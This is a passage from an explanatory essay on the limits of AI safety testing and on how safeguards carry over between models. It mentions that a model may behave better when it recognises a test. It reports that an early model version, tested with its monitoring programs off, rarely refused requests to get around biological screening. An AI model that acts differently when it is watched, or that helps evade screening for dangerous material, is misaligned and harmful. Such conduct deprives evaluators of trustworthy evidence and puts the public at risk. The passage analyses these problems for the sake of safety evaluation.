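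Six days after the release, OpenAI also revised its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 clean tests, it could still fail three times in every 1,000 uses, or 30,000 times a day in a service that handles 10 million requests a day.

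Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI advises readers to consider its findings on this problem alongside the clean results. A follower has a further difficulty, because the leader tested a different model from the one the follower plans to release.

A safeguard can fail to carry over even between two models from the same company. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's newest model would help a user get around screening for dangerous biological material. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate programs that watch for them. With those programs switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike test versions of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Versions with all the production safeguards refused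 every time, so the finished product did not have this gap.

SecureBio received the model on October 26 and sent its first findings on October 30. By November 6, OpenAI had supplied a corrected version that refused every request in that test, even without the separate programs. The model went on sale on November 17. A rival that had read only the results for GPT-6 Astra could easily have assumed that training alone was enough and left out the separate programs to save money. It would have had no reason to suspect a problem until it ran the same test on its own model.

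A lie about a safeguard would be much more dangerous than a false lead about training. A leader might hope to embarrass a rival that adopted the flawed safeguard, but the failure could also help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. The leader's own country could be among the victims, and governments might respond by restricting the whole industry. A purely selfish leader would therefore have good reason to tell its rivals the truth about safety, even while it misled them about everything else. However, its rivals would have no easy way to tell which of its claims were true.
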